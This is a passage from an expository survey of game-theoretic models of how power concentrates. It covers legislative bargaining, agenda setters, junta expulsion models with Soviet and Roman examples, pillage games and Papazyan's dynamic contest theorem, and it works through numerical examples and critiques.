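The same thing happens without a last round. Let λ be the smallest share that any proposer keeps in any equilibrium. (In the simplest case, the members are equally patient and the same random process picks the proposer in every round.) If today's proposal fails, the next proposer will keep at least λ, so everyone else together can expect at most 1 − λ. Today's proposer needs votes only from people who will not propose next, and can buy them for at most δ(1 − λ). That leaves the proposer at least 1 − δ(1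 − λ). Since λ is the smallest share that any proposer keeps, it must be at least this large:

λ ≥ 1 − δ + δλ, so λ(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − δ, so λ = 1.

The first proposer takes everything whenever a proposal needs q votes and members can always rule out at least q people as the next proposer. This holds even if members differ in patience, risk aversion or their chances of proposing later. If members can rule out fewer people, the first proposer may get less. In a large legislature of very patient members under majority rule, the first proposer's share is 50 per cent if members can rule out nobody, 60 per cent if they can rule out a quarter of the members, 75 per cent if they can rule out two-fifths, and 100 per cent if they can rule out half.

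The first proposer has this power even if they will never propose again. The power comes from a commitment problem that the next proposer faces. If Bob could bind himself to divide the money equally, Cat would refuse Ann's penny. But Cat knows that Bob will want everything when his turn comes.

Predictability would not matter under a unanimity rule, because Ann would also need Bob's vote. When the right to propose rotates and everyone must agree, patient members get roughly equal shares. Ali, Bernheim and Fan find that a weaker version of their result holds even when members dislike inequality. They conclude that rules meant to make a legislature more transparent may make its decisions more unequal. Whether the same people benefit each time depends on how the legislature picks the first proposer, and a new random draw for each bill would still give everyone equal prospects.

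### Having the last word

These bargaining games end when a proposal passes. In many legislatures, however, members can reopen the matter, so passing a bill only changes the default for the next proposal. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2004), in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, find that the advantage then moves from the first proposer to the last.

Their main example is pork-barrel politics, in which each member wants a local project that everyone pays for. Suppose there are five members, and each project costs every member about $1 and gives $4 to the member whose district gets it. Nobody has a project yet. The members take turns proposing a list of projects, in an order they all know, and Eve goes last.

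If nothing has passed by the final round, Eve proposes her own project and the two cheapest others, because she needs only two votes besides her own. The three members whose projects are included each gain $4 and pay $3, while the other two each pay $3 and gain nothing.

In the previous round, the members can work out what Eve will do with any default, and at least two of them can see that she will leave out their projects. They would rather pay for one project than for three, so they join Eve to form a majority for a list that contains only her project. Once this list is the default, Eve keeps it because it is her favourite outcome. Compared with never having met, she gains $3 and the other four lose $1 each.

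This outcome is certain if enough members have a turn to propose (at least four in this example) or if Eve also has an earlier turn. Letting more people propose can therefore make the result more unequal. With a single round, three members get their projects, but with many rounds and proposers, only Eve does. Shorter games usually end this way too. If there are at least three rounds and nobody proposes twice in a row, only the last proposer gets a project in more than three-quarters of the possible orders of proposers, whatever the initial default.

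When members divide a fixed sum instead, the last proposer always gets at least half. The share is exactly half in some equilibria and the whole sum in others, because members who will receive nothing whatever the outcome can vote either way. If they always resolve this indifference in the same direction, the last proposer gets nearly everything in a large group.

Eve would have much less power if some option could beat every other in a majority vote. Bernheim and colleagues prove that such an option wins whatever the default, as long as a majority of members get to propose or at least one proposer likes it best. For instance, on a single issue with single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite would win, even if Eve made the last proposal and hated that option.

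### One person who makes every proposal

Ali and colleagues combine McKelvey's agenda setter with voters who look ahead. The setter, who has no vote, makes every proposal for a fixed number of rounds. Whatever passes becomes the new default, and the default after the last round takes effect. The setter can adapt each proposal to the votes so far but cannot make binding promises about later proposals.

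Their result depends on a condition they call *manipulability*. A problem is manipulable if, for every policy x other than the setter's favourite, there is another policy y that both she and a majority of voters strictly prefer to x. In other words, she can always find a majority to take one more step with her. Ali and colleagues prove that if there are enough rounds, she gets her favourite policy in every equilibrium and from every default if and only if the problem is manipulable. (When there is a continuous range of policies, she may get only very close to it, and the theorem needs an assumption about ties.)

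Dividing money is manipulable, because the setter can always take from one voter and give a little to herself and everyone else. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat start with $50, $30 and $20, the setter has nothing, and there are three rounds. In the equilibrium that Ali and colleagues describe, she takes the largest remaining share in each round. The shares below are in the order Ann, Bob, Cat, setter:

| Round | Default | Proposal | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails |
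|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 30, 20, 0 | 0, 30, 20, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 20, 80 |
| 2 | 0, 30, 20, 50 | 0, 0, 20, 80 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 20, 80 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 20, 80 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 20, 80 |

Ann and Bob vote yes in the first round because they would end up with nothing even if they defeated the proposal. In the last round, the setter can always take one voter's share, because the other two lose nothing and let the proposal pass. With two rounds left, she can take two shares. So if Ann and Bob defeated the first proposal, they would lose their money in the second and third rounds. Cat votes no in every round and loses each vote.

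Ann and Bob are indifferent, so they could just as well vote no, and the result partly depends on how they vote. If indifferent voters support the setter in the last two rounds but oppose her before that, she ends up with $80 instead of $100, and Cat keeps $20. Offering Ann and Bob a few cents in the first round would not help the setter, because they know she would take the money back later. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that voters always resolve a tie between the same two final outcomes in the same way.

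Ties are not what gives the setter her power, however. In another of the paper's examples there are four policies and nobody is ever indifferent between two of them:

| Player | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Ann | Z | W | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z | W |
| Cat | Y | Z | W | X |

The default is Z, which all three voters prefer to W. With one round, the setter proposes Y, the only policy that beats Z, and Bob and Cat vote for it. With two rounds, the voters know that if they reject Y in the first round, it will pass in the second, and if they accept it, the setter will move on to X. Ann and Bob prefer X to Y, so they accept. With three rounds, rejecting Y in the first round leads to X, and accepting it leads to W. Ann and Cat prefer W to X, so Y passes, then X, then W.

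All three voters would be better off if they agreed to reject everything and keep Z. But in the last round, Bob and Cat would gain by breaking the agreement to get Y. Neither the voters nor the setter can commit, but this hurts the voters more. Ali and colleagues leave open how much power the setter would lose if voters formed blocs that she could not split.

The setter's power also depends on the deadline. If voting can go on until she stops or loses a vote, she can get only Y in this example. Once Y is the default, Bob and Cat refuse to move to X, because they know that she would then move to W, which they both like less than Y. With a deadline, she can offer X in the last round, when Bob and Cat don't have to worry about a later move to W. Ali and colleagues argue that most real negotiations have a deadline, since a legislature cannot go on debating this year's budget next year. They also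 point out that a setter may benefit from creating a deadline if there isn't one.

Their model helps explain how a monopoly over proposals becomes control over outcomes. It does not explain how anyone gets or keeps that monopoly, because it assumes that only one person may propose and that voters cannot replace her. As evidence that agenda control matters in practice, Ali and colleagues cite Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler, who found that committee chairs in the United States Congress have disproportionate influence on policy. This finding fits the model, although chairs may also have other sources of influence.

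### Why more issues help the setter

On a single issue, the setter's power is limited. Suppose the five members of the village hall favour annual fees of $10, $20, $30, $60 and $100, and a treasurer without a vote makes all the proposals and wants the fee to be $100. If the default is $30, she cannot raise it, because three members oppose any increase. If the default is $45, she still cannot raise it, because the same three members will accept only a lower fee.

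The treasurer does better if the default is bad for most members. Suppose the default fee is $5 and each member wants the fee to be as close as possible to their favourite. The member who favours $30 will accept anything up to almost $55, because $55 is as far from $30 as $5 is. The treasurer can therefore get nearly $55, but further rounds will not get her more.

With three or more issues, the setter can almost always get her way. Ali and colleagues prove that the problem is manipulable for nearly every combination of ideals, provided that everyone judges policies by their distance from their own ideal. With three issues, from any policy other than the setter's favourite, there is a plane of directions in which she can take a small step and be almost no worse off. The voters want to move in different directions within this plane, but there is nearly always some direction that suits a majority.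 The setter proposes a small step that way, combined with an even smaller step towards her own ideal, so that both she and the majority gain.

With two issues, the small steps that leave the agenda setter almost as well off lie along a line. At some policies, the voters who want to move one way along that line balance those who want to move the other way, so she cannot find a majority. If her ideal lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideals, there is always some policy where she gets stuck. This applies to the clerk in the council example if the clerk's ideal is the third budget, since $12 million for schools is far below what any councillor wants. With one issue, the agenda setter has no such steps, because every step moves policy directly toward her ideal or directly away from it.

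Varied preferences therefore help the setter because they give her more majorities to choose from. But even if the voters' ideals are close together and hers is far away, three issues are generally enough for her to get what she wants. This gives her a reason to combine questions that the legislature could decide separately. She can add an issue on which the default already suits her, or attach transfers of money to the bill. Such transfers make any problem manipulable under every voting rule that gives no voter a veto. Three rounds are then enough under majority rule, but the setter may need nine if a proposal needs eight votes out of nine, because she can take from only one voter at a time.

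### When today's division is tomorrow's default

When a legislature divides money every year, the default is often last year's division. Tasos Kalandrakis (2004) studied a game of this kind with three members. Each year a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a new dollar, and if the proposal fails, last year's shares apply again. In the equilibrium he found, from some point on every proposer takes the whole dollar, no matter how patient the members are or how equal their initial shares were.

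The first proposer needs only one partner and can leave the third member with nothing. Suppose last year's shares were 60 cents for Ann, 40 for Bob and none for Cat. If Ann is the next proposer, she can ask for the whole dollar. Cat loses nothing by agreeing and could gain later, when she is the proposer. If the shares stayed at 60, 40 and 0, she would have to buy a vote from Ann or Bob, but if Ann has everything, Bob will have nothing to lose and Cat can take the whole dollar with his vote. Once one member has everything, the next proposer can always get the vote of a member who has nothing.

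Power is extremely concentrated in any single year, but over 30 years each member can expect to take everything about ten times. The members have equal prospects, as in Baron and Ferejohn's game, but their incomes vary much more from year to year.

In *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, Nunnari studies a similar game in which one member can veto any change. Whatever the starting shares and however patient the members are, the veto player's share eventually gets arbitrarily close to the whole.

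The process is easiest to see if members care only about the current year. Suppose Ann has a veto and the shares are 40 cents for Ann, 30 for Bob and 30 for Cat. When Ann proposes, she can offer 70, 30 and 0, which Bob accepts because he loses nothing. The next time she proposes, she can take Bob's 30 cents with Cat's vote, because Cat has nothing left to lose. When Bob or Cat proposes, they can take money only from each other, because Ann will veto any loss to herself. Her veto also lets her keep the whole dollar once she has it.

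If Bob helps Ann take Cat's money, he will be next. A patient Bob foresees this and asks for more in return. Nunnari finds that patience slows the process but does not stop it. Giving the veto player fewer chances to propose also slows it.

Every member in these two games wants more money for themselves. No member stays ahead for long when chance picks the proposer and nobody has a veto, but when one member has a veto, that member ends up with almost everything. Since the members' motives are the same in both games, the difference comes from the rules. Both games also assume that the losers keep their seats and votes, and that money won in one year buys no advantage in the next. Cat could not go from nothing to the whole dollar if the other members could throw her out while she was poor.

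## Models of coalitions that can expel their members

When members of a coalition can expel one another, a member who has a vote now may lose it later. In a junta, the usual example, no court can enforce promises between officers, and any group of them with enough soldiers can arrest the rest.

Tullock claimed in his 1987 book *Autocracy* that juntas tend to end in dictatorship, and a simple argument supports him. If five officers share the income of a state, four of them can each gain by expelling the fifth and dividing his share. Three of those four can then gain by expelling another, and so on until two remain and the stronger gains by expelling the weaker.

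*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) recounts how the Soviet leadership shrank in roughly this way after Lenin's death in 1924. Seven men shared power at first. Stalin allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev to stop Trotsky from succeeding Lenin, and then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky to expel Kamenev and Zinoviev. Trotsky stayed out of that fight and lost his place soon afterwards. By 1930 Stalin had removed Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky too.

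But the officers in the argument for Tullock's conclusion never look ahead. Kamenev and Zinoviev helped Stalin against Trotsky and were his next victims. If they had foreseen this, they might well have refused to help.

### Allies who may turn on each other

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, asked what happens when everyone does look ahead. (Their better-known articles of 2008 and 2009 use the same model.) Each player has a fixed, publicly known amount of power, such as a number of soldiers, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. Any coalition with more than half of the remaining players' power can expel the others permanently and without loss to itself. When the expulsions stop, the players who are left divide the state's income in proportion to their power. Players cannot make binding promises.

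A *stable ruling coalition* is a winning coalition with no part that is able and willing to expel the others. The exact definition works upwards from the smallest coalitions, writing γ(X) for the total power of coalition X:

- A single player is stable.
- A coalition X of two or more players is stable if it contains no smaller coalition Y that is itself stable and has γ(Y) > γ(X)/2.

Suppose two officers, Ann and Bob, have 3,000 and 4,000 soldiers. Bob has more than half of the 7,000, so he can expel Ann and the pair is unstable. Any pair is unstable unless both officers have exactly the same number of soldiers.

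If Cat joins them with 5,000, any two can beat the third, as in the council with 3, 4 and 5 votes, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. None of them trusts the others, so Ann refuses to join either Bob or Cat in an attack, and Bob refuses to join Cat. All three therefore stay in the junta, with 25 per cent of the income for Ann, 33 per cent for Bob and 42 per cent for Cat.

A fourth officer, Dan, brings 7,500 soldiers. He is the strongest of the four but has less than half of the total of 19,500. Any three officers can expel the fourth, so the question is which trios would then hold together:

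| Trio | Total power | Strongest member against the other two | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob, Cat | 12 | 5 against 7 | Yes |
| Ann, Bob, Dan | 14.5 | 7.5 against 7 | No |
| Ann, Cat, Dan | 15.5 | 7.5 against 8 | Yes |
| Bob, Cat, Dan | 16.5 | 7.5 against 9 | Yes |

Since shares are proportional to power, each officer prefers the stable trio with the weakest partners. Cat would get 42 per cent with Ann and Bob, but at most 32 per cent in a trio with Dan. Ann and Bob also do best in the trio without Dan. The three of them therefore expel Dan, the strongest officer, and he gets nothing.

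Dan would be better off with fewer soldiers. If he cut his force to 4,500, the stable trio with the least power would be Ann, Bob and Dan, with 11,500 soldiers between them. They would expel Cat, and Dan would get 39 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that players may want to give up their guns for this reason. Disarming helps Dan only if the others can see that the soldiers have gone and know that he cannot call them back. Cat would also have a reason to disarm once Dan had.

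With powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3, however, all four officers stay. The strongest has just under half of the total of 41. If anyone helped him expel a colleague, he would have more than half of the remaining power and would then expel everyone else. The other three could beat him by 21 to 20, but the officer with 11 would then outweigh the two with 7 and 3, so those two refuse to join. These officers are just as greedy as those in the junta that expelled Dan, and the outcomes differ because power is distributed differently.

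Requiring a larger majority for expulsion can endanger a member who was safe under simple majority. If Ann, Bob and Cat need more than 60 per cent of a group's power to expel someone, Bob and Cat become a stable pair, because Cat's 56 per cent of their joint power is no longer enough to expel Bob. Together they have 75 per cent of the trio's power, so they expel Ann.

### Deaths and impatience

Among officers of almost equal strength, a junta is stable only if its size is one less than a power of two, such as three, seven or fifteen. A junta of three is stable because any two officers who expelled the third would form an unstable junta of two. In a junta of four, five or six, some group of three can expel the rest and then hold together. A junta of seven is stable because three officers are too few to win, and a larger group that won would then shrink to three.

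Stable juntas are therefore fragile unless their members can agree on replacements. If one of the seven officers dies, three of the remaining six expel the others. If one of those three then dies, the stronger survivor expels the weaker and rules alone.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on dictatorship, retell the aftermath of Stalin's death in 1953 in these terms. They give Khrushchev, Malenkov, Bulganin, Beria and Stalin powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, which makes the five a stable group. Once Stalin is gone, Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin can expel Beria and remain stable as a group of three. Beria did fall within months, but the trio did not last. Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955 and Bulganin lost it in 1958, which left Khrushchev in charge. Nobody measured these men's power, so the example shows only that the model could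 produce such a story.

The model also needs players who care enough about the future. To see how much, let Ann, Bob and Cat divide a new income every year, with a yearly discount factor of δ. If Ann helps Bob expel Cat, she gets 3/7 of this year's income and then nothing, because Bob will expel her before the next division. If she refuses and peace lasts, she gets a quarter every year, which is worth 1/(4(1 − δ)) today. She therefore joins the attack if:

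3/7 > 1/(4(1 − δ)), so 1 − δ > 7/12, so δ < 5/12

Bob is willing to attack however patient he is, because he ends up with everything. So if δ is below about 0.42, the trio shrinks to one man within two years. If players care only about the current year, a junta of any size ends with one ruler, because expelling the weakest member benefits all the others.

A yearly discount factor of 0.42 is very low, but officers may discount the future that heavily because they doubt they will live to see it. An officer who thinks the regime has a 40 per cent chance of surviving the year has little reason to protect next year's share. Tullock's conclusion therefore fits juntas that expect to fall soon better than juntas that feel secure.

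### When the stronger side might lose

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, 51 soldiers always beat 49. Polborn and Polborn use a contest function instead, which is a formula giving each side's chance of winning from the power each side holds. Attackers with total power a beat defenders with total power d with probability:

aᵅ/(aᵅ + dᵅ)

The parameter α sets how much power matters in a fight. A side with 60 per cent of the power wins 60 per cent of the time if α = 1, 69 per cent of the time if α = 2, and almost always if α = 100. There are at most three players. Losers leave the game, while winners may fight each other or share the prize in proportion to their power. Fighting costs nothing, and the players do not mind risk.

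Two-member juntas are unstable here too. If α is above 1, a fight gives the stronger member a chance of winning that exceeds his share in peace. For example, with powers of 0.6 and 0.4 and α = 2, he can have 60 per cent of the prize for certain or a 69 per cent chance of all of it, so he attacks. If α is below 1, fights favour the weaker member, so he attacks. At exactly α = 1, neither gains by attacking. So once three members start fighting, they almost always end with one ruler.

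Let the powers of Ann, Bob and Cat be 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, with α = 2. If Ann joins Bob against Cat, she has to win that fight and then beat Bob:

0.63²/(0.63² + 0.37²) × 0.30²/(0.30² + 0.33²) = 0.744 × 0.452 = 0.336

This is better than her peaceful share of 0.30. Bob has a 0.407 chance of ending up with everything, compared with a peaceful share of 0.33, so they attack. Ann knows that Bob will turn on her afterwards, but she joins him because she has a 45 per cent chance of beating him.

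If α = 100, strength decides nearly everything and she refuses. The table gives her share of the prize in peace and her chance of winning it all in a war:

| Ann's situation | α = 2 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the peace | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| She joins Bob against Cat | 0.34 | 0.00007 |
| She stays out while Bob and Cat fight | 0.42 | 0.000000002 |

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, Ann could keep the peace by refusing, but in Polborn and Polborn's, Bob can attack Cat without asking Ann. Once he does, Ann can't have peace, because whoever wins will attack her next. That will almost certainly be Cat if she stays out, or Bob, who is a little weaker than Cat, if she joins him. Her chance of surviving is tiny either way, but it is tens of thousands of times higher if she joins. Bob can predict that she will, so he attacks and ends up with everything, even though Ann and Cat both preferred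 peace.

Luck plays almost no part in this result. The trio is stable in one model and unstable in the other because the models differ in who can start a war. Polborn and Polborn prove more generally that the middle member attacks the strongest, and the weakest joins in, whenever the three differ in strength, none has half of the power, and α is high enough.

A different pattern arises when the third member is better off waiting, because staying out of the first fight means having to survive only one round instead of two. Polborn and Polborn see this pattern in the Second Triumvirate, in which Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus shared power in Rome. Octavian moved against Lepidus in 36 BC while Antony stood by, and then defeated Antony.

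Stable trios are rare because joint attacks are the greater danger when α is low and one-sided attacks are the greater danger when it is high. Members are more likely to agree on a joint attack at low α because the weaker partner has a fair chance of beating the stronger one afterwards. No trio is stable if α is below 1, and practically none is if α is above 20. Between those values, a trio can be stable only for a small range of powers, mostly where the two weaker members together have barely more power than the strongest.

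If Ann, Bob and Cat have powers of 0.21, 0.30 and 0.49 and α = 1.2, the trio is stable because each of them does better in peace. Ann would get 0.202 by joining Bob and 0.195 by joining Cat, so she refuses both. Bob would get 0.296 by joining Cat. Cat would get 0.488 by attacking both of the others at once and 0.472 by fighting them one at a time. For some of them, the advantage of peace is less than one percentage point, which a small grudge or a little overconfidence could outweigh.

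### Taking property instead of expelling people

Powerful agents can also rob weaker ones instead of expelling them. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) analysed games in which any coalition can take wealth from a less powerful one, at no cost and with certainty. If wealth gives power, each robbery also changes who can rob whom.

Jordan looked for a *stable set* of divisions of wealth, meaning that no robbery leads from one division in the set to another, but some robbery leads into the set from every division outside it. A robbery counts only if the players who gain from it are together more powerful than those who lose. With three players whose power equals their wealth, the stable set consists of nine divisions. One player has everything in three of them, two players have half each in another three, and one player has half and the others a quarter each in the last three.

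The division into a half and two quarters lasts for much the same reason as the junta of three. Suppose Ann has $50 and Bob and Cat have $25 each. Ann and Bob could rob Cat, but if Ann gained even a dollar, she would have more than half of the wealth and could then take everything Bob had. Bob therefore will not help her, and he cannot rob Cat alone because they are equally strong. An equal split of $33.33 each is not in the set, because any two players can rob the third and end up with half of the total each.

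A small change in wealth can upset these balances. If Bob has $26 and Cat has $24, Bob can take all her money, which leaves him level with Ann. The junta with powers of 3, 4 and 5 survives small changes in its members' income because income does not affect their strength. The stable set also does not indicate which of the nine divisions a society will reach, and these range from a fairly broad distribution to complete concentration.

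Richter and Rubinstein (2024) observe in *Equilibrium in the Jungle* that economists usually assume people trade voluntarily. Their model goes back to Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), also titled *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, which replaced trade with force. People are ranked by strength, and anyone can take anything from a weaker person. The model has no coalitions. In equilibrium, nobody wants anything that a weaker person has. This equilibrium results when the strongest person takes what she likes best, the second strongest then chooses from what is left, and so on.

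The strong can take what they want from the weak in the jungle, but holdings need not end up concentrated, because people can consume only so much. Three people who need one house each will end up with one house each. If all three want the house by the lake, the strongest gets it and the weakest gets the house that nobody else wants. If they want different houses, everyone gets their favourite, and strength makes no difference. If they want money and can never have enough of it, the strongest takes it all. Having different goals therefore makes concentration less likely in this model, and conflict is worst when everyone wants the same thing.

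Piccione and Rubinstein show that several standard results about competitive markets also hold in the jungle. One is that the outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. Efficiency is a weak requirement, since giving everything to the strongest person is also efficient if she wants it all. The jungle is also a poor model of juntas, because the weak cannot join forces against the strong in it.

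### Bribes, costs and mistakes

If the officers in the junta of 3, 4 and 5 could make binding promises, Bob could promise Ann half of the income, she would accept because she now gets only a quarter, and they would expel Cat. Riker's theory of 1962, which allows such payments, predicts the smallest winning coalition for this reason. The commitment problem, which people often blame for the failure of power-sharing, therefore keeps three people in power in this junta instead of two.

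War also does no damage in these models. If it destroyed part of the prize, the stronger member of a pair might prefer to leave the other alone. A member who dislikes risk might also prefer peace, since many people would rather have 45 per cent of a fortune for certain than a 60 per cent chance of all of it. However, Polborn and Polborn argue that peace between two can make war among three more likely, because attackers have less to fear from their partners afterwards.

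In one example, Ann, Bob and Cat have powers of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and α is 2.2. A war destroys more of the prize when the two sides are more evenly matched. Cat attacks Ann while Bob stays out. Cat and Bob then keep the peace, because fighting each other would destroy 38 per cent of the original prize. Cat expects 0.525 from this plan, compared with 0.5 if she never attacks.

Polborn and Polborn's formula implies that this trio would be unstable if war had no cost, although they say it would be stable. If Cat attacked, she would have a 62 per cent chance of beating Bob and then a 97 per cent chance of beating Ann, which gives her a 60 per cent chance of taking everything. Ann would not help Bob, because her own chance of taking everything is 3.5 per cent if she waits and 2.3 per cent if she joins him. The example therefore shows that the cost of war can leave two rulers in power instead of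 one, but not that it can upset a stable trio. It also suggests that, without that cost, stable trios are even rarer than Polborn and Polborn report.

These models assume that everyone knows exactly how strong the others are. The junta with powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3 would last if its members had the facts, but a small mistake can leave it with one ruler. If the two weakest officers believe that their joint power is 11.5 instead of 10, they will think it safe to help the officer with 11 expel the strongest. The three will win by 21 to 20, and the officer with 11 will then expel the other two. The models also assume that people can reason several expulsions ahead, which laboratory experiments can test.

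In their survey, Egorov and Sonin, who built the original model with Acemoglu, describe a balance between factions that cannot defeat each other as typical of many dictatorships. They reject the view that struggles in these regimes are usually winner-take-all. They cite studies finding that African ruling coalitions are relatively large and represent ethnic groups in proportion to their size, and historians who concluded that even Stalin, in his last decade, could not act without first putting together a temporary coalition. The African findings fit a model in which large coalitions can be stable, but they would fit other explanations equally well, such as a ruler who buys support widely. A cabinet seat may also bring only formal power.

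The models of expulsion also fix each player's strength at the start, although holding office usually makes a player stronger. Egorov and Sonin account for this in an example where three factions begin with powers of 3, 4 and 5, and the leader's faction gains 1 each year. If the strongest faction leads, it has 7 after two years, equal to the other two combined. After a third year it would have 8 and could expel them both. The smaller factions therefore replace the leader after two years, and they choose the new one from the weakest faction, which will take longest to become a threat. Regular changes of leader can keep all three factions in power indefinitely, but only if the other two replace each leader before its faction becomes stronger than theirs combined.

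## Models of competition to accumulate power

The models of expulsion mostly take each player's strength as given, but in the models below, which economists call dynamic contests, players build it. Power in these models is an asset, like an army or a party's network of donors, that takes resources to build, decays without upkeep, and raises its owner's chance of winning the next conflict. Players cannot expel rivals or form alliances, so any concentration comes from their separate decisions about how much power to build.

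### State against society

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive*, study a contest between the elite that controls the state and the rest of society. The elite's power is the state's capacity to tax, police and administer, while society's power is its capacity to organise assemblies, protests or strikes. Each side's power lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks by a fixed amount per period unless that side invests to replace the loss. The two sides then fight over the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The stronger side usually wins, but the weaker side can win by luck if the two are closely matched.

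Because luck matters most in close fights, a little extra power is worth most when the sides are level. Suppose that a side with a lead of g wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4g)), and that the income is worth 1:

| Gap in power | Stronger side's chance of winning | Value of a little more power to either side, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.07 |

When the elite and society are evenly matched, each gains by adding power, and both keep building it until they reach the maximum. Acemoglu and Robinson call the result an inclusive state. When one side is far ahead, neither gains much by adding more. That gain is the same for both, so to explain why only the weaker side gives up, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that power takes more effort to build below a certain threshold, since a tax office or a trade union is hardest to build from scratch. A side that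 falls too far behind lets its power decay to zero, and the other settles at a moderate level. The country ends up with a despotic state if the elite is ahead and a weak state if society is.

Which of the three outcomes a country reaches depends on where it starts. Acemoglu and Robinson named their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor* after the range of starting points that lead to balance. A war that strengthens the state may therefore move a country with a weak state into the corridor, or push a balanced country out of it into despotism.

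Their historical examples are Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro, which they say differed mainly in the initial strength of the state. The Swiss cantons had assemblies and sworn alliances that could resist the local nobles and the Habsburgs. In Prussia, Frederick William I won the right to collect taxes himself in 1653, and later taxed without the consent of the representative Estates. In Montenegro, clans revolted against an attempt to raise taxes in 1853, and a member of one of those clans killed the ruling prince in 1860.

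In the model, the state is strongest where society is strong too. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that in 1860 taxes came to about 10 per cent of national income in Switzerland and 5 per cent in Prussia. But the Swiss central government collected only about 1.8 per cent. They found no figures for the cantons' taxes at the time, so they inferred them from the ratio of local to federal taxes since 1965. The comparison is suggestive at best, and their three cases cannot test the theory because they were chosen to illustrate it.

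### From two rivals to many

Papazyan extends this model to any number of players and argues that the corridor closes as the number grows. His theorem is the most direct formal case for the claim that power inevitably concentrates. The players can be individuals, families or organised groups. In each period they inherit power from their predecessors, decide how much to add, and compete for a prize worth 1. If there are N players and player i has power xᵢ, then:

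P(i wins) = e^(λxᵢ) / (e^(λx₁) + … + e^(λx_N))

The parameter λ sets how strongly power affects who wins. At λ = 0 every player has the same chance, and at very high values the strongest player almost always wins. Only differences in power count, so a player with 3 units has the same chance against one with 2 as a player with 103 has against one with 102.

Each additional unit of power costs more the faster a player builds power. Already having more power may lower this cost but never raises it. Papazyan also initially caps how much power anyone can hold. Each player lives for one period and ignores later ones.

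For a player who wins with probability p, the marginal value of power is λp(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half and falls towards zero for players who are almost certain to lose or to win. Players add power as long as its marginal value exceeds what they must give up to get it.

Papazyan proves that only three kinds of outcome are stable, meaning that society returns to them after a small disturbance:

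- *Equality.* Either everyone is at the cap or everyone has no power.
- *Oligarchy.* At least two players, but not all of them, are at the cap, and the rest have no power.
- *Dictatorship.* One player has power and nobody else does.

The starting point again decides which outcome a society reaches. If three players begin close together, they drive one another up to the cap. If two begin well ahead of the third, those two drive each other up and the third gives up. If one begins far ahead, the other two give up. With three players, the weaker ones can fall behind even when everyone faces the same costs. For example, if the chances of winning are 60, 20 and 20 per cent, a little more power is worth 0.24λ per unit to the strongest player and only 0.16λ to each of the others.

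When everyone is at the cap, each player wins with probability 1/N. Equality at full power is therefore stable only if:

(N − 1)λ/N² > c

Here c is the marginal cost of upkeep, the cost per unit of the last bit of power needed to offset decay. Suppose λ = 4 and c = 0.3. With two players, the left-hand side is 1, far above c. With 12 players, it is 4 × 11/144 = 0.306, so equality of power just holds. With 13, it is 4 × 12/169 = 0.284, and equality of power fails. Each of 13 equal players has less than an 8 per cent chance of winning, and a little more power raises that chance too little to justify the cost.

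Equality survives in larger groups if power is more decisive or easier to maintain. For example, if λ rises to 8, equality holds with up to 25 players. A law that made power harder to maintain would reduce the group size at which equality survives, even if it was intended to protect equality. Papazyan stresses that a higher λ helps only societies that are already close to equality. In unequal societies, it gives the leaders more reason to extend their lead.

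### Why a dictator or a few oligarchs can last

People without power have so little chance individually that oligarchs mainly have to worry about one another. Suppose k oligarchs are at a very high cap. Each wins about one time in k, however many powerless people there are, so the condition for stability is the one above with k in place of N. In the example, a country of any size can have up to 12 oligarchs but not 13. (Papazyan's formula for the largest possible number gives 26, but this does not follow from his own stability condition. With 26 oligarchs, a little more power is worth only 0.15 per unit, half its cost.)

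A dictator has no close rival, but every powerless person has a slight chance of winning. With λ = 4 and c = 0.3, a dictator adds power until the chance of winning, p, reaches 92 per cent, where 4p(1 − p) = 0.3. This takes about 1.2 units of power in a society of 13, 2.3 in a society of 1,000 and 4.1 in a society of a million. The power needed grows much more slowly than the population because each extra unit multiplies the dictator's odds of winning by e⁴, or about 55.

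Dictators of large societies are therefore stronger than dictators of small ones. No subject has a reason to challenge them alone. In the society of 1,000, each subject wins less than once in 10,000 conflicts, and gaining a little power would barely change that.

Dictatorship survives at any group size only if the cap on power rises without limit. If nobody can hold more than 1 unit, dictatorship in this example fails once there are more than 614 people. Everyone else's small chances of winning then add up, and the dictator wins too rarely for the last bit of power to be worth maintaining.

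### What the theorem depends on

*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) stated that power "inevitably" falls into the hands of a few in large societies. The 2025 version replaced "inevitably" with "generically". Even this weaker claim depends on several assumptions, and changing some of them reverses the result.

One problem is internal to the model. Papazyan concludes that only dictatorships and small oligarchies remain stable in large societies, but by his own conditions, equality with nobody holding power can be stable too. Among 1,000 people without power, a little power is worth only 0.004 per unit to any of them. If the first bit costs more than that, nobody starts. The model needs such a cost anyway, because otherwise a dictator's subjects would start building power too. (If the first bit costs next to nothing, both arrangements last only approximately, because people without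 power keep building tiny amounts and letting them decay.)

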